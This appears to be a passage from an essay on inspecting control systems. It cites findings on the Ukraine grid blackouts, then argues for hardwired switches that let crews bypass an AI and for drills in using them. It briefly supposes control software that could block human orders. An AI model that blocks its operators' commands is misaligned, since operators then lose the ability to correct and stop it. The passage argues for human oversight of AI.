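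SANS and E-ISAC found that the attackers in Ukraine caused the blackouts by operating the power companies' own control systems. Their malware helped them get in and delay the recovery, but it could not have cut the power by itself. An inspector who checked only whether the control software worked as designed would probably have passed it. A broader inspection would have been more useful, because the remote connections appear to have lacked a second login check and nobody seems to have been monitoring the control network for intruders.

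An examination also can't show that the staff are able to act. A plant might have a switch that bypasses the AI completely, but a crew that has never used it or trusts the AI too much to use it.

Designers can make the examination much easier by limiting how much equipment human control depends on. If a switch starts and stops a pump through its own wires, an engineer can check those wires without understanding the AI. The crew can then practise with the switch, and inspectors can watch them use it. A regulator that could make only one improvement should probably require such switches, because training can improve a crew's skill but can't help if every order passes through software that can block it.
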